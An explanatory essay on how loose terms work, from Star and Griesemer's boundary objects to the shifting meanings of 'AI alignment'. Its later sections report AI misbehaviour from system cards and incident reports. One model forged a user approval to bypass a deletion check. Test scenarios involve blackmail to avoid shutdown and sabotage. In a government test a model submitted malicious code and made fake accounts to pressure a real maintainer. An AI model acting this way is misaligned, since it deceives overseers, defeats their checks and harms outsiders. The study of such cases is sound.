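# How loosely shared terms work in AI policy and research: "alignment", "AI safety" and "frontier AI"

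## What is a boundary object, and what is interpretive flexibility?

An engineer and a researcher can both say "We should put more money into alignment" and vote for the same budget, even if the engineer wants a chatbot to follow its users' instructions more reliably and the researcher wants to stop very capable AI from seizing control.

Researchers, companies, funders and governments all use the terms "alignment", "AI safety" and "frontier AI" in AI policy, and all three are loose. Alignment is roughly the task of making AI systems do or pursue what they should. AI safety is the prevention of harm from AI. Some speakers apply "frontier AI" to the most advanced models of the moment, and others to any model capable enough to be dangerous. Sociologists of science have studied loosely shared things since the 1980s, and two of their ideas apply here. A boundary object is a thing or concept that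 several communities use in their own way but all recognise as the same, so that they can work together without agreeing. Interpretive flexibility is the fact that different groups can read the same object or word differently. Many writers wrongly treat the two as synonyms. Almost any word can be read in several ways, but far fewer words help people who disagree to work together.

### The museum in Berkeley

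The best-known account of boundary objects is *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), by the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer. They studied the 1907–1939 papers of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, to learn how people with very different aims had built a working research institution.

Annie Montague Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908 and chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell as its first director. Darwin had said little about the environmental forces behind natural selection, and Grinnell wanted to develop a theory that the environment itself evolved and drove the process. To show this, he needed many people to collect records over decades of which animals lived where, and at what season and time of day. Alexander had little interest in the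 theory. She saw California's animals disappearing and wanted a record of them before they were gone. She paid for the building and the salaries, reviewed the budget closely, and contributed more than 20,000 specimens.

The other parties had different aims. Amateur naturalists enjoyed the expeditions and hoped that a link with professional science would give their conservation work more authority. Backwoods trappers wanted money, and Alexander complained to Grinnell that it was almost impossible to get them to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull. The university's administrators wanted prestige and measured the museum's value in dollars, which annoyed Alexander.

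Nobody settled these differences, and the museum flourished anyway. Star and Griesemer drew a general lesson: "Consensus is not necessary for cooperation nor for the successful conduct of work." They were also amending an account of science by Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law, in which a scientist recruits allies by recasting their concerns to fit the scientist's own programme. At the Berkeley museum, several people were recruiting one another at once. Grinnell chose research problems that suited the region Alexander wanted to document, and her money then paid for a research centre as well as a record of the fauna.

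The parties shared specimens, field notes, maps and the state of California itself. Star and Griesemer called these boundary objects and defined them as "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" yet "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". Their definition adds that such objects are weakly structured in common use and strongly structured when a single group uses them for its own purposes. For an amateur, a preserved bird could be a piece of the California worth saving. For Grinnell, it was an entry in a list of the species found at one place, which he could compare with maps of temperature and rainfall.

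They found four types at the museum, and did not think the list complete:

- Repositories are ordered collections with a standard index, such as a library or the museum's store of specimens. People can take what they need from one without first negotiating over what it is for.
- Ideal types are descriptions vague enough to fit no single case exactly. The museum's example was the species, a concept that describes no actual specimen but that amateurs and professionals could both use.
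- Coincident boundaries give different contents the same outline. The collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites. The biologists' maps had the same state borders and filled them with shaded "life zones", an ecological concept.
- Standardised forms carry the same information between people who work far apart. Collectors filled one in whenever they obtained an animal.

A word like "alignment" is closest to an ideal type, and Star later gave an example of how far an ideal type can drift from the facts and still be useful. David Ferrier, a nineteenth-century British physician, used electrical stimulation to map functions on the brains of monkeys. He had no human subjects, so he copied the marked areas onto a drawing of a human brain. Star compared this to explaining Cleveland's traffic with a plan of the Paris metro. His paper was still a great success. Clinicians and physiologists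 could talk to each other over the map, and each adapted it to plan operations or study lesions. The example is also a warning that a concept's success in bringing two professions together is poor evidence that the concept is right.

### The part about methods

Star and Griesemer gave two reasons for the museum's success, boundary objects and methods standardisation. Methods standardisation meant that people agreed on how to do and record the work without agreeing on theory or purpose.

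Grinnell gave collectors exacting instructions. They had to number every item from an expedition, whether a road-kill, a nest or an egg, in one running series. They had to note the altitude and county of capture, punctuate properly, and pack even faeces in small labelled envelopes or boxes. Above all, they had to take thorough notes, including details that seemed trivial, because nobody could tell what later researchers would need. The rules were simple enough for someone who knew no evolutionary theory to follow, and they made the results usable for someone who did. In Star and Griesemer's terms, the rules covered "how" but not "why", so a collector and a biologist who might have disagreed about evolution could still label specimens the same way.

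The collectors would accept only so much discipline. They already had to camp in the wilderness, catch elusive animals and bribe farmers, and overly strict rules would have got in their way. But with too little discipline, information decayed on its way to Berkeley. Grinnell's protocols were therefore partly a record of bargaining, and Star and Griesemer thought that protocols which merely impose one group's vision on the rest are sure to fail.

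Star found an example in the archive of what happens without the methods. Among the receipts from a desert expedition was a dried-out bluebird, with a letter to Grinnell from someone who had found it in the front yard and wanted to know what it was. Grinnell had evidently not had the heart to throw it away. But it had no proper label and no record of habitat, and a curator told Star that a specimen without a label is just dead meat. The bird was useless to zoology, even though the letter writer and the zoologist were both interested in it.

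Later scholars mostly took up the idea of boundary objects and neglected the standardised methods described alongside it. *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts* (Lee, 2007) traces this neglect to the original study, whose title mentions boundary objects but not methods. The surviving records also came mainly from the museum's managers, a bias that Star and Griesemer admitted, so they contained little evidence of how the amateurs had negotiated over the standards. Yet standardisation is part of the definition of repositories and standardised forms, and Lee argues that maps and political borders depend on it too.

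Lee also complained that researchers had begun to call everything that passes between two groups a boundary object. One of her examples was Bechky's study of a company that made equipment for the semiconductor industry. Engineers there gave their drawings to assemblers, who found them too abstract to work from, and the misunderstandings lasted until somebody explained the drawing in words or produced something tangible. Lee doesn't count these drawings as boundary objects because a boundary object, by definition, meets the information needs of each group that uses it.

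Her own fieldwork followed a newly formed team of exhibition designers for a year. They came from different disciplines and had no common procedures. They used sketches and other materials to push at the boundaries between them and to work out who would do what, and she named such things "boundary negotiating artifacts". This is a serious problem for applying the museum model to a young field, because Grinnell's collectors had a rulebook almost from the start. People who don't yet have shared procedures may be fighting over a shared word, among other things.

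### Star's correction

By 2010 "boundary object" had become a popular phrase in medicine, organisation theory, history and elsewhere, usually as a name for anything that different people interpret differently. Star responded in an essay published in French as *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* ("This is not a boundary object!", 2010) and in German in a collection of her work, *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung* (2017). She had always thought it slightly unseemly to police other people's use of the concept, but audiences kept asking her whether everything was a boundary object, and she decided that they deserved a reply.

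The reply was that interpretive flexibility is one of three components of a boundary object. It is also the least distinctive, since any object can mean different things to different groups. For example, one group might use a road map to find a campsite, while another uses the same map to find animal habitats.

The second component is the structure of the shared work. Boundary objects grow out of what groups need to know and do when they want to cooperate, and their material and organisational form suits those needs. Star used "work" broadly, and would have included skiing and surfing. She also used "object" broadly, to mean anything that people act towards and with, so a theory can be one. By "boundary" she meant a shared space, rather than the edge most readers think of.

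The third feature is movement between vague and precise versions of the object, which Star said users of the concept most often ignored. The groups share a vague version, and each group develops it into something precise enough for its own tasks. Without these local versions, the object would only be vague. The shared version remains in common use, and groups that cooperate without consensus move back and forth between the two, which Star called "tacking", like a boat sailing against the wind.

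Star thought the concept of a boundary object was most useful at the level of organisations, but she accepted that a single word could be one in certain circumstances. When archaeologists and classical philologists worked together on the Rosetta Stone, a few of its words, or even one, might have served as a boundary object because of how the two groups' work fitted together. She distinguished this from ordinary ambiguity, since every spoken word is open to interpretation. For studying that, she recommended the philosophy of language, such as Wittgenstein's idea of language games. Similarly, she agreed that people read the American flag differently but thought this didn't take the analysis very far. She would rather have studied the people who make, advertise and distribute the flags, and how their work connects.

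By this standard, whether "alignment" is a boundary object for an engineer and a risk researcher depends on what they exchange, not just on whether they both use the word.

Boundary objects can also come to an end. Star wrote that over time people, often administrators or regulators, try to control the tacking between the loose version and the precise versions and to make them equivalent. Her example was digital mapping, where coordinates and databases replaced older maps and flattened the difference between a shared sketch and a locally adapted one. Every standard, however, leaves some cases "not elsewhere classified", and the people in that category may start a new boundary object. A statutory definition of a loose word is such a standard, so it may also flatten the difference between the word's loose and precise uses and leave out people who then start a new boundary object.

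### Flexibility that ends

Interpretive flexibility is a separate and slightly older idea. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, proposed studying technologies the way sociologists had begun to study scientific findings. One rule of that approach was symmetry, which required sociologists to explain accepted and rejected findings by the same kinds of cause. For example, physicists accepted X-rays and rejected N-rays, a supposed form of radiation, but sociologists could not explain the difference by appealing to the fact that only X-rays exist. Applied to machines, the rule forbids the explanation that a design won because it was the best one, since different groups may disagree about which design is best.

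Pinch and Bijker used the bicycle as their example. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* recounts that many different machines existed side by side in the late nineteenth century, all with an equal claim to the name. The question is how one of them became *the* bicycle. The analyst starts with the "relevant social groups", those that explicitly attach a meaning to the machine, and finds them by looking for people who talk about it in the same way. For the high-wheeled Ordinary of the 1870s, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* names bicycle producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and anti-cyclists, who are included because opponents also give the machine a meaning. Women and older men wanted safe transport, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022), while young men rode for sport and to show off, so the demands for speed and safety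 favoured different designs.

Closure is the process by which one interpretation prevails and the others fade or disappear. *The Social Construction*, a set of lecture notes on the theory, describes two ways this happened for the bicycle. One is rhetorical closure, in which somebody simply declares the problem solved, as bicycle advertisements did when they praised improved safety features. Closure depends on the relevant groups coming to see the problem as solved, which may have little to do with the machine.

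The other way is to redefine the problem. Dunlop offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration. It was ugly and hard to engineer, and sport cyclists didn't mind vibration, so few people liked it. Then air tyres turned out to be faster. Sport cyclists did care about speed, and people accepted the tyre as a way to go faster rather than as a cure for vibration. After 1898 people took the air tyre and the diamond-shaped frame for granted.

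Both routes to closure can apply to words. If a developer called its model "aligned" and convinced its customers, it would achieve rhetorical closure even if nobody had settled what the model ought to do. An example of redefinition would be a company that took up alignment research because obedient products sell, and so led a large group of people to start using the word with no interest in the dangers that had worried its earlier users.

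The two studies thus suggest different expectations of a loose term. In Pinch and Bijker's history of the bicycle, looseness is a stage, and the main interest is in how it ends. At the museum Star and Griesemer studied, it lasted for decades and was useful throughout. A historian of a word has to find out which pattern the word follows, and this can change, since a term may support cooperation for years until a regulator or a dominant company fixes its meaning.

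### Four tests for a shared word

Star's conditions and the museum case together yield four tests for a boundary object, though Star herself wrote no checklist. The tests are demanding, and a word that fails them can still be powerful. It may be an empty signifier, which has no fixed meaning and rallies different groups, or a counterfeit boundary object, whose users wrongly believe they all mean the same thing by it.

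1. Do at least two groups use the word for what they all recognise as the same thing, while each has a more precise version for its own work? If every group is equally vague, the word fails. It also fails if one group has forced its version on the rest, since Star and Griesemer counted coercion and silencing as alternatives to boundary objects.
2. Do the groups do something together by means of the word? A joint experiment or a common reporting scheme would count. Appearing at the same conference, or signing the same statement, is weak evidence.
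3. Have they agreed on how to do and record that work, even though they disagree about why it matters? This is the test of Grinnell's labels, and the bluebird fails it.
4. Does anything travel back and forth between the loose common version and the precise local ones, in a form that the receiving group can use? If one group's results mean nothing to another until somebody translates them, the word is in the position of the engineers' drawings.

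## How did "AI alignment" come to have so many meanings?

Before there was a field called AI alignment, people who worried about very capable machines talked about "Friendly AI". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) used the term for AI that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals and that benefits humans without harming them. He wrote it for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He thought such AI might very quickly improve far past the human level, so he ruled out any solution that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs.

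Yudkowsky was fairly precise about which machines he meant, but much less so about what they should do. On what would count as friendly behaviour, he wrote: "Ask twenty different futurists, get twenty different answers." One futurist might picture an AI running a city's traffic system, and another a superintelligence managing all the matter in a solar system. Yudkowsky hoped that facts would settle some of the disagreement. If two parties fought over which side of the road to drive on, but both wanted fewer accidents, a Friendly traffic controller could choose the safer side. That doesn't help when people want different things, and the field still had this problem after it changed its name.

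### From "value alignment" to "AI alignment"

Nobody has established who coined the term "AI alignment". Most accounts come from participants who reconstructed the history years later on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early discussion. One of them, in the thread *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, found a rarely cited 2002 paper on "value alignment" by Shapiro and Shachter, and a November 2014 essay in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem". A participant in another thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, asked Russell at an event whether he had coined the term, and he said he had not.

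Also in 2014, MIRI published a research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI's announcement quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described superintelligence as "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Only one of the agenda's main technical sections was about how a machine might learn values. The others were about designing agents that reason reliably and tolerate errors, including work on decision theory and uncertainty about logic. "Aligning" thus covered mathematical research as well as the choice of what a machine should value. The word also avoided a misunderstanding of "Friendly AI" that Yudkowsky had needed to warn against, that such an AI would have a copy of human friendship instincts.

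In *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) date the noun phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016 and trace it to Yudkowsky, Taylor and colleagues, and Paul Christiano, all of whom were concerned with very capable future systems. Taylor and colleagues (2016) wrote about aligning "advanced ML [machine learning] systems" and listed eight research areas, some about giving a system the right objective and others about limiting the damage when the objective is slightly wrong. Many of these areas already interested other machine-learning researchers, who could now work on alignment without first taking a view on superintelligence.

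Christiano had called his subject "AI control" and had a blog of that name. He later recalled, in a comment on the post *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, that he switched to "alignment" in 2017 at the suggestion of MIRI and Rob Bensinger, who offered it as a synonym for Bostrom's "control problem", the problem of how people can get an AI they have built to act on their behalf. At one point he used the new term very broadly, defining it in a call for funding proposals (*AI alignment topics*) as building AI systems "which robustly advance human interests". That definition would have admitted almost any applicant, but the funding criteria limited the money to work on existential risk from AI and excluded short-term problems.

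Institutions then took up the name. The LessWrong timeline lists a newsletter in April 2018, the Alignment Forum in July 2018, and a decision by Wikipedia's editors in April 2020 to rename "motivation control" as "alignment". The AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind also adopted the word. The participant who compiled the timeline concluded that nearly every current use descends at least partly from MIRI. Russell switched to other names, including "provably beneficial AI".

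### An AI that tries

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, gave a narrower definition, under which an AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." This definition covers the AI's motive but not its knowledge or skill. Suppose A buys apples for H because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano would call A aligned, because it was trying to do what H wanted and was only mistaken about what that was.

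This left out a good deal that other people had included:

- Working out what is right, or what humans really want, was a separate problem. An aligned AI would try to find out and might fail.
- Ordinary incompetence was also separate. An aligned AI could overlook a harmful side effect, or even build an unaligned AI by accident.
- Locking an AI in a secure box was outside alignment too, since a box restrains an AI that wants the wrong things and does not change what it wants.

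Christiano made the cut because he thought the excluded problems were much less urgent and would probably need quite different techniques. He also admitted that the definition was "extremely imprecise", since nobody knew what it meant for a machine to try. Training selects an AI for some objective, but the AI may not have that objective as its motive. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproductive fitness, but most of what people want is something else.

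Christiano later called this narrower idea "intent alignment". Its definition doesn't mention superintelligence or catastrophe, and this omission mattered a great deal afterwards. He cared about both, but the definition also covers a fairly modest program that fails to do what its operator wants.

In the same year, Leike and colleagues asked in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". This wording has "behave" in place of "trying" and "user" in place of the operator. An experimenter can observe behavior, and "user" is also what a company calls its customers.

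### Gabriel's question

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, took up the part of the problem that Christiano had set aside. He divided the challenge into a technical question, how to build values or principles into a machine reliably, and a normative question, which values or principles to build in. He pointed out that writers in the field had treated desires, intentions and values as much the same thing. He distinguished six possible targets for alignment and found a difficulty with each.

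| Target | The AI does... | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the person tells it to do | King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | what the person means | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | what the person's behaviour suggests | Addicts choose what harms them, and deprived people may learn to want little |
| Informed preferences | what the person would want if rational and well informed | A well-informed person may still want to hurt someone |
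| Interests | what is objectively good for the person | Stealing may be in someone's interest, but that doesn't entitle them to steal |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Somebody has to choose the values |

Gabriel favoured the last of these, in the form of principles that leave room for personal direction within moral limits. Because people reasonably disagree about morality, he thought the task was to find a fair way of choosing principles they could still accept, not to discover the true moral theory and program it in. This gave political philosophers a way into the field and made "who has the right to decide?" a question about alignment.

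Gabriel doubted that engineers could solve the technical part first and load the values later. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This resembles utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise happiness, so this method may suit utilitarian values better than a theory of individual rights that nobody may trade away. Having the machine learn its values from human conduct doesn't remove the choice of values, because someone must still decide whose conduct to include.

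### The word goes into a product

In 2022 OpenAI used "alignment" to describe something its customers could notice. Its large language model GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on a web page, which is not the same as doing what somebody asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how such models sometimes produced untruthful, toxic or unhelpful outputs, and concluded: "In other words, these models are not aligned with their users."

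Their remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback, had three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.
3. The researchers adjusted the language model so that it gave answers which the reward model scored highly.

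They named the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was also somewhat less toxic when asked to be respectful, but no less biased on two standard tests.

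A product team could want this without any theory of superintelligence. The main training runs for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training a larger model. The method, which Christiano and others had first developed on simulated robots and Atari games, also interested theorists because it was a component of several proposals for aligning superhuman systems. Christiano had also run OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021), and he co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were not facing the problems specific to superhuman AI, but they could see which techniques worked on real systems with real users.

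The two groups shared a procedure as well as a word. Like the collectors at the Berkeley museum, they could agree on how to do the work without agreeing on why. Ouyang and colleagues came close to saying this in a footnote that distinguished alignment research from work using much the same technique by its purpose. They wrote that companies already routinely tuned models on human data, but did so to make a model perform well in a particular use rather than to advance the alignment of general-purpose models.

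The meaning had changed, though. A model that stated a falsehood out of ignorance could still be aligned under Christiano's 2018 definition, like the assistant who bought apples, but in the new usage the falsehood itself was evidence of misalignment.

Ouyang and colleagues took up Gabriel's question. They cited his distinctions and wrote that they had aligned the model to "the inferred user intention for simplicity". They also listed the people whose preferences had shaped it: the contractors, who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time; the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions; and the OpenAI customers who supplied prompts, who were drawn from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees. They didn't claim that any of these groups was the right one. A model that follows its user's intentions will also follow harmful ones. When told to be as biased as possible,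 InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

### The complaint about dilution

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and within weeks some early users of the word "alignment" were worried about what it was coming to mean. Christiano published *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* that December. He put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction at around 10–20%, and feared that people annoyed by timid chatbots would come to see alignment as "making AI systems inoffensive". They might then oppose work to prevent an AI takeover because they opposed a company's content rules. One commenter thought this was already happening with image generators. Stability.ai had delayed Stable Diffusion 2.0 to retrain it without sexual images, and the backlash had led people to think about training their own models. Another commenter wrote that "alignment"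 had "transmuted" into making AI express the correct politics. Someone replied that this was inaccurate even for ChatGPT, where honesty and helpfulness were still bigger concerns.

Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, agreed with Christiano about the risk of a backlash. But in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term applications*, he objected to treating work on existential safety as unrelated to present systems.

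Others made the stronger complaint that alignment had meant preventing AI from killing everyone until companies took the word over. Christiano rejected this too, writing in a comment on *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* that the word had never had that meaning. Russell had meant matching an AI's objectives to human values, and MIRI had written of AI that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Both are broader than avoiding extinction. Yudkowsky had used the term even more broadly, for all research relevant to building advanced AIs such that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world". Christiano called this an "absolutely terrible definition" because almost anyone could argue that their work qualified. He thought the community had defined its terms badly and that alignment had no pure original meaning.

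Christiano's opponent in that exchange conceded that alignment had never referred exclusively to existential risk, but said that on LessWrong it usually had, and that teaching GPT to understand and follow instructions better just made it more capable. Christiano replied that teaching a model to understand instructions improves its capability, while training it to follow instructions it already understands is alignment. The distinction is sensible, but InstructGPT's training data couldn't be used to apply it. A contractor who ranks one answer above another doesn't record whether the model that gave the worse answer misunderstood the request or understood it and did something else.

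The complaint is therefore weak as an account of the word's history, but stronger as a warning that the word can mislead readers. Someone who learned it on LessWrong and then read about a company's progress on alignment could easily have thought this meant progress toward preventing catastrophe.

Defenders of the wider use pointed to its benefits, the clearest of which was in research methods. Ouyang and colleagues observed that earlier alignment research had mostly consisted of theory, small artificial problems and public test sets, whereas they could test a technique on a commercial system. Christiano likewise thought that work on existing models could motivate and ground research that might later help to prevent a takeover. The wider use also came with jobs, since OpenAI was advertising for an alignment team and companies had a commercial reason to pay for the work. It is less clear how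 much of this was due to the word, because companies were already tuning their models on human data and would presumably have continued under another name. Some critics thought the money was part of the harm, because more useful models would be more profitable and would speed up the development of dangerous ones, though Christiano thought this effect was small.

### Where the usage has gone since

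The word kept spreading after 2022. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) found writers using it to refer to human standards, wants, motives, preferences, intentions, goals and values, as well as to avoiding far-future catastrophe. They compared it to an empty signifier, but noted that anyone who pays people to rate a model's answers must either tell them what to look for or deliberately leave it to them. One team that said it wanted summaries of good "quality" gave its raters guidelines that included "Present tense should be preferred", which few people would have guessed from the word "alignment".

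Gabriel's question has also broadened. He had mostly considered one person and one AI, but *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should also take account of people other than the user. Researchers have coined "thick", "collective", "socioaffective" and "decolonial" alignment. Jha and colleagues sort most current uses into three ideals: doing the task reliably, avoiding social harm and avoiding an AI takeover. They place InstructGPT under the first.

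Some people now openly hold the view that Christiano's opponent raised as an objection. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* states that safety and alignment "are AI capabilities", which become more critical as people use AI for more important things. The associations of "alignment" have changed too. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* reports that its author wrote in a 2021 PhD thesis that "AI alignment" had become more popular than "AI safety" and referred more specifically to existential risk. More recently, a researcher told the same author, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff".

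## What do researchers, companies, funders and governments mean by "alignment" today?

Gabriel's six targets are different views of what an AI should be aligned to. Jha and colleagues point out that alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word should also say what is being aligned. It could be a model's answers to some prompts, a product together with the people who use it, or the goals of a machine that nobody has built yet. Jha and colleagues argue that researchers often disagree about this as well as about the target, and they sort current uses of the word into three readings.

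### The three readings

Jha and colleagues call one reading of alignment "task reliability", meaning that a system is aligned when it does what "we want it to do". A developer could align a vision model so that it captions photographs accurately, or a language model so that it makes fewer things up. They also say a system is misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output. By that standard, almost every system is somewhat misaligned, and alignment is hard to distinguish from competence. It is also unclear who "we" are, since they refer in one place to tasks that users set and in another to what developers intend. Users and developers usually want the same thing, but a chatbot that refuses to help a user build a bomb is following its developer's wishes over its user's.

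Social judiciousness concerns what happens when people use a system. The system is misaligned if its outputs "create, perpetuate, or exacerbate undesirable societal trends". For example, a recommender system might maximise clicks, as its designers wished, but leave its audience addicted or more polarised. It would be misaligned in this sense even though it succeeds on the first reading, and inspecting the program alone would not reveal the fault. Jha and colleagues trace such failures to biased or unreliable training data, and to powerful or malicious people who use AI for their own ends. They concede that researchers who study these harms don't always call them alignment problems, so this category is partly their own.

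On the takeover avoidance reading, a system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". The worry is about future systems that are smarter than people and whose goals differ from the ones their developers meant to give them. Such a system would have a reason to hide its goal and behave well until nobody could interfere, which the literature calls deceptive alignment. The definition is wider than the name, because a program that somebody built to run scams also optimises for undesirable effects, with no takeover in sight. In their comparison of the readings, Jha and colleagues narrow it to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI):

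| Reading | What is being aligned? | Aligned to what? |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Locally measurable AI behaviours | Developer intentions |
| Social judiciousness | Deployed AIs in realistic settings | Some external normative standard |
| Takeover avoidance | Optimisation target of AGIs or ASIs | Non-takeover targets |

Jha and colleagues think the readings compete, since work that helps with one can set back another. They don't claim the list is complete, and "bidirectional" alignment between humans and AIs, for example, arguably falls outside it. They also built the list from research papers, whose writers can define their terms as they like, while a company or a government often has to use the word for several purposes at once.

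### One company's alignment chapter

When Anthropic releases one of its Claude models, it publishes a system card, a long report on how the model did in tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, has a chapter of nearly fifty pages called "Alignment assessment". Anthropic upgraded the pair two months later (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but the September card shows in detail how a leading developer uses "alignment".

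The testers were looking for "concerning misalignment-related behaviors", especially those likely to matter more as models improve. Their list includes lying, excusing harmful actions, reward hacking (earning a high score by a trick instead of doing the task) and attempts to escape the sandbox, the closed environment in which a model runs. A researcher worried about takeover would study these behaviours in a present-day model. The same chapter also reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to hallucinate inputs or claim falsely that it has finished a task. Any customer would want that, whatever their view on superintelligence, and it fits task reliability. The alignment summary in Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, also mixes the two kinds of concern, listing risky behaviour that the model starts by itself near hallucination and sycophancy.

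Anthropic mostly covered social judiciousness in a chapter separate from alignment. That chapter, "Safeguards and harmlessness", includes its tests on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, child safety, political bias and election integrity. Other companies may classify such tests differently.

Some cases in the card fit none of the readings well. Anthropic monitors its models' behavior when its own staff use them. In one session, a check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation. Fable 5.1 got past the check by attributing to the user a sentence the user had never written, "Bypass limit for deletes please". The deletion would have freed computing power for an experiment. Anthropic found workarounds of this general kind in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and judged that they were "aimed at completing the user's task rather than pursuing any independent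 goal".

So the model wasn't incompetent, and it had no hidden aim of its own, unlike the AI in a takeover story. Christiano's 2018 definition doesn't settle whether the model was aligned, because an assistant who forges an employer's signature to finish an errand for them is arguably still trying to do what the employer wants.

The standard is also not simply obedience to the customer. Businesses give a model standing instructions called system prompts, and some of these ask it to assert things it knows to be false. Anthropic reports as a fault that Mythos 5.1 follows such prompts more readily than recent Claude models do, when it judges the harm to be low. This would count as good alignment if the "we" in task reliability were the business.

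The card also applies "aligned" to both models and products. Anthropic's safeguards pass some risky requests from Fable 5.1 to older models. With these safeguards on, the product measured as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic noted that the older models may be less able to give dangerous help. A safety measure can therefore make a product score lower on alignment than a model tested alone.

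Anthropic uses the word more narrowly when it estimates the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". Its claims concern whether models have strong covert capabilities, whether they might have "severe pervasive misalignment" that nobody has noticed, and whether safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm. This is takeover avoidance with little else mixed in. It is also the sense behind one sentence in the system card's summary, where Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from "alignment risks" from very low to low. A reader of that summary who goes on to the finding about hallucinated inputs has met two senses of the word in a few pages. (There is a third, since Anthropic also promises to hire data workers only through platforms "aligned with our belief in" fair pay.)

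### Aligning a character

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the training behind these models and combines two readings of "alignment" in one line of experiments. The tests address the concerns of a researcher who fears takeover. They place a model in a fictional dilemma where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime, and measure how often it does so. But the training aims to bring the model closer to the constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. In the table's terms, the standard for this training is the developer's intentions, although these include a good deal of ethics.

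The document helped on these tests. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in dilemmas very similar to those in the tests, and the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations worked equally well, even though the user had the ethical problem and Claude only gave advice. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer in this set to fit the constitution, and when they left that step out, the rate was 19%.

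A model that had learned a written standard of conduct therefore did better on a test that stood in for takeover, at least in fictional scenarios and at Sonnet 4's level of ability. This is some evidence that using "alignment" to mean both following such a standard and avoiding takeover is not always careless.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that, in a story about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI character had a name other than Claude. They suggest that the model was then detached from the character that safety training had given it, and fell back on what it had learned about AIs from its original training text, including science fiction. If they are right, part of what Anthropic aligns is a character, and the same model can also act outside that character. The table has no row for a character, which is more than a set of measured behaviours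 and is neither an optimisation target nor a deployed product.

### Two government uses

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, though the institute found that no harm resulted.

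The institute's first report, in August, was about "unsanctioned agent behaviour". In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, alongside Anthropic's assessment. "Unsanctioned" describes what happened: the model did something the testers had not allowed. "Alignment failures" is a diagnosis that puts at least some of the fault in the model. One could also blame the open internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this incident and three similar ones both to a failure of operational security and to two "alignment issues": motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions "in pursuit of a narrow task".

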